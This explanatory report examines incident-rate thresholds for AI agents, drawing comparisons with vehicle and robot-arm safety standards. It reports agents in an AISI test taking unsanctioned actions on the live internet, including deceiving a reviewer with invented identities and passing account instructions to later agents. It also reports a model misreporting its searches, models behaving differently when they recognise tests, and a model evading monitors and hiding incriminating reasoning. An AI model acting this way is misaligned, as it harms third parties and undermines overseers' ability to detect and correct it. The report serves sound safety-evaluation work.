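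A robot arm can be unsafe even if its sensor passes every test. The 2025 standard requires checksums, which show whether someone has changed the safety settings. A checksum can confirm that the force limit is still 280 N, but not that 280 N was the right limit. For example, if a mechanic bends down to look for a dropped screw, the arm may hit her face at a speed that engineers chose for contact with hands.

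A limit on force also requires a limit on how often the function that enforces it can fail. The 2011 edition of the standard generally required safety functions to reach "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The 2025 edition sets a binding minimum for each function. The arm may still bump the mechanic as often as the work requires, provided the force stays within the limit.

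## Incident thresholds for AI agents that act through software

The workshop's robot arm can only hurt someone within its reach. An AI agent that writes code, uses websites and sends messages can affect people anywhere, so limits on force or speed don't apply to it. But the Lund study counted software among autonomous systems, so its two concerns, quality and safety, should still apply. For an agent, quality means completing its tasks with correct output, and safety depends on how often it does something harmful or unauthorised.

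Suppose the town gives an agent access to its email and the shuttle's booking software, and asks it to answer complaints and fix bugs. If the agent uses a colleague's password to make a repair it lacks permission for, the town has had a security incident, even if the repair works perfectly. Stopping to ask for permission would leave the task unfinished but harm nobody.

In a post about GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, OpenAI distinguishes two ways such a model could cause harm. Malicious people could misuse it, or the model could take unauthorised actions of its own. An incident rate suits the second case better, because the rate of misuse depends on how many attackers try and how quickly they adapt.

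### What a model could do and how often it does harm

AI developers already use thresholds, but mostly capability thresholds, which concern what a model could do. An incident threshold concerns how often it does harm. Like a capability threshold, the European requirement for a special licence to drive a lorry is based on the damage a lorry could do, whatever that lorry's own crash record.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity.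 With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI still released Astra, with stronger safeguards, because crossing the threshold requires safeguards but does not prohibit release. Someone must then judge whether the remaining risk is small enough, and an incident threshold could help. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" does not specify a number, much like "unreasonable risk" for cars.

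Developers can test whether a model crosses a capability threshold before release, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. However, capability thresholds don't distinguish between equally capable models that behave very differently. Two models may both be over the same threshold even if one attempts an unauthorised break-in once in 1,000 tasks and the other once in 10 million.

Most policy work still concentrates on capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluator METR, counts twelve company policies meant to keep risks at an "acceptable level". Writing for OpenAI in September 2026, Lehane called for mandatory national regulation in the US based on capabilities (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human capabilities (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence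 to preserve human control*, 2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One of the proposed measures is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity would help compare models' capabilities, but it doesn't measure how often they do harm.

### The European code of practice

Providers of general-purpose AI models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later.

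Commitment 4 of the code, reproduced by ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, covers systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. Signatories must specify acceptance criteria for these risks, determine whether their model's risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that the criteria must use measurable risk tiers based on capabilities. Providers choose the level of risk they accept, but must do so in advance so that they can't relax it when a release is due. Vehicle testers set the permitted number of incidents before a test for the same reason.

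Carmakers in the EU also propose their own criteria, but they can start from an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The code suggests no such figure for AI models. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also applies to providers of models, not to AI systems. The town's agent is a system because it combines a model with tools and permissions.

As of late 2026, no developer or regulator appears to have published an incident frequency that it accepts for AI agents. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, OpenAI has warned that countries define AI incidents differently, and has suggested common severity levels and reporting thresholds. These thresholds would determine which incidents a company must disclose, but would not limit how many it may have.

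### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The *Incident Report* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026 contains the figures needed for a rough incident rate. AISI had tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to win approval for it, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, so in this report's terms these were incidents but not accidents.

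| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4% to 15% for the overall rate and 10% to 36% for Mythos 5 alone. The true intervals are wider because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI also traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity.

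Neither rate measures how often these models misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, a combination the public cannot get. The task was hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or acting on the open internet. These conditions probably raised both rates, although some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

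Even with no incidents, 122 independent runs would have shown only that the incident rate was below about 2.4%, at 95% confidence, by the formula used in vehicle testing. An agent with a 2.4% rate would cause about 24,000 incidents in a million runs. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million independent runs without an incident.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

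In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, looked for a way to avoid such long tests. They wanted to use a few hundred requests to predict what would happen over many thousands.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single answer doesn't show how likely a request is to produce unwanted behaviour. A request that a model refuses today may produce it once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this likelihood the request's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sending the request many times, or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. A request with a high elicitation probability that happens to get a harmless answer is a kind of near miss.

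The more requests people send, the higher the largest elicitation probability among them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to grow in a regular way:

−log(largest probability) = constant × (number of requests)^(−k)

They estimate the constant and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test, then extend the curve. In this invented example, the exponent in the probability halves each time the number of requests rises tenfold:

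| Requests | Largest probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | Forecast |

Small probabilities can also add up. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the largest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the probabilities instead of just the highest.

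They also tested whether giving a model a role, such as health assistant, would make it choose actions that increase its power or prevent a shutdown. Forecasts of how often this would happen were off by a factor of about 11 on average, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000. The questions were multiple-choice, so the answers may not reflect what an agent would do in real work.

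A tenfold error is acceptable in an early warning but too large for showing that a system meets a limit. The method also assumes that future requests resemble the test requests, and attackers can make that assumption false by adapting. Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000, while popular models answer billions of requests a day. Researchers who estimate car crashes from near misses face a similar difficulty, because the curve may not continue beyond the data.

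### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They cut off real, anonymised conversations with an existing model after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted the replies that showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they compared these forecasts with the rates in actual use.

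The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the only release with forecasts fixed before the researchers looked at the results, the method was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the earlier model's, because many of the rates hardly changed.

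The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed based on the forecast, but its actual rate would have been more than three times the limit. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between their test environment and the real product, which they say they have since addressed.

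Replaying conversations can still miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Agents are also harder to replay than chatbots, because their actions change files and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. In coding tasks, a judging model could hardly tell the imitated responses from real ones.

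### Why vehicle methods transfer badly

Exposure for vehicles can be measured in hours or kilometres, but AI agents have no agreed unit. An agent that takes an unauthorised action once in 10,000 steps will do so in 0.1% of tasks with 10 steps, but in about 5% of tasks with 500. It could therefore meet a per-step limit but fail a per-task limit, and this difference matters more as agents work for longer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence gives models more opportunities for unwanted actions. The company had paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its earlier tests had missed.

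AI agents also lack a human baseline, because nobody keeps records of how often office workers exceed their authority. For driving, police reports show roughly how often people crash. OpenAI instead compares each model with the one before it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This resembles the French railway rule of "at least as good as the existing system", but that rule is based on the assumption that people have already accepted the existing system's risk. OpenAI later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

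Failures are also correlated across copies of an agent, so a thousand copies do not count as a thousand independent tests. Robotaxis share software too, but the AISI agents also passed on accounts and instructions to later agents, so one copy's discovery can change how the others behave.

Language models can often distinguish tests from real use, which a shuttle on a test track cannot do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify runs as one or the other. It classified at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The share for replayed conversations was much closer to that for real ones, which is a strong argument for testing by replaying conversations.

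A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. The LessWrong essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points to a test modelled on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. Misbehaviour in that test fell from 55.4% with Sol to zero with Astra, but in realistic work environments it fell only by a factor of two or three. Recognition could explain the gap, but so could training aimed at that kind of incident. Conversely, a model may do things in a simulation that it would not do in reality. Transformer reports that AISI observed Astra often considering whether its environment was simulated. AISI also noted that in earlier incidents other companies' models had mistaken parts of the real world for a simulation before overstepping their limits.

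The last difference, and the hardest to deal with, is that the harm from a capable agent's worst incident has no natural limit. A crash involving the town's shuttle can injure only its eight passengers and some people nearby. Suppose most of the agent's incidents cost €100, but one in a million costs €1 billion. These rare incidents add €1,000 to the average cost per incident, ten times as much as all the others together. Even after 100,000 incidents, the town would have only about a 10% chance of having seen one, so its records would probably make the agent look far safer than it is. This is a good reason to keep capability thresholds even if someone develops a workable incident threshold.

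The town can set its own ceiling on harm by restricting what the agent is allowed to do, as a workshop limits the force of its robot arm. If the agent can refund at most €50 and can't change the booking software without approval, a limit of one unauthorised action in 10,000 tasks becomes meaningful. To show that it meets this limit, the agent would have to complete about 30,000 tasks without an unauthorised action, which might take a busy office less than a year.

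Counting unauthorised actions requires detecting them. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever it uses tools, partly by reading the model's written reasoning. But Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers asked it to. A falling incident count could therefore mean fewer incidents or worse detection, as with a shuttle that records only the near misses its own sensors detect.

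### A shelved release and the first safety cases

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about its work. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* cites reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

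Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. In this report's terms, it improved on one aspect of quality but fell short on safety. OpenAI did not let the gain offset the shortfall, which shows that the company had some minimum standard, but Jain's statement did not give a rate that the model would have had to meet.

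On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines therefore treated safety cases as a goal rather than a requirement, and they did not cover the use of finished models. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

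Engineers in safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Aviation engineers can build their safety cases around the established limit on catastrophic failures. A developer of AI agents must first choose the unit of exposure, the kinds of incident and the acceptable rate of each, and then defend those choices along with the test results. The September guidelines do recommend one kind of threshold that would block further work, based on how often a model recognises that it is being tested. That rate affects how far anyone can trust the other measurements.
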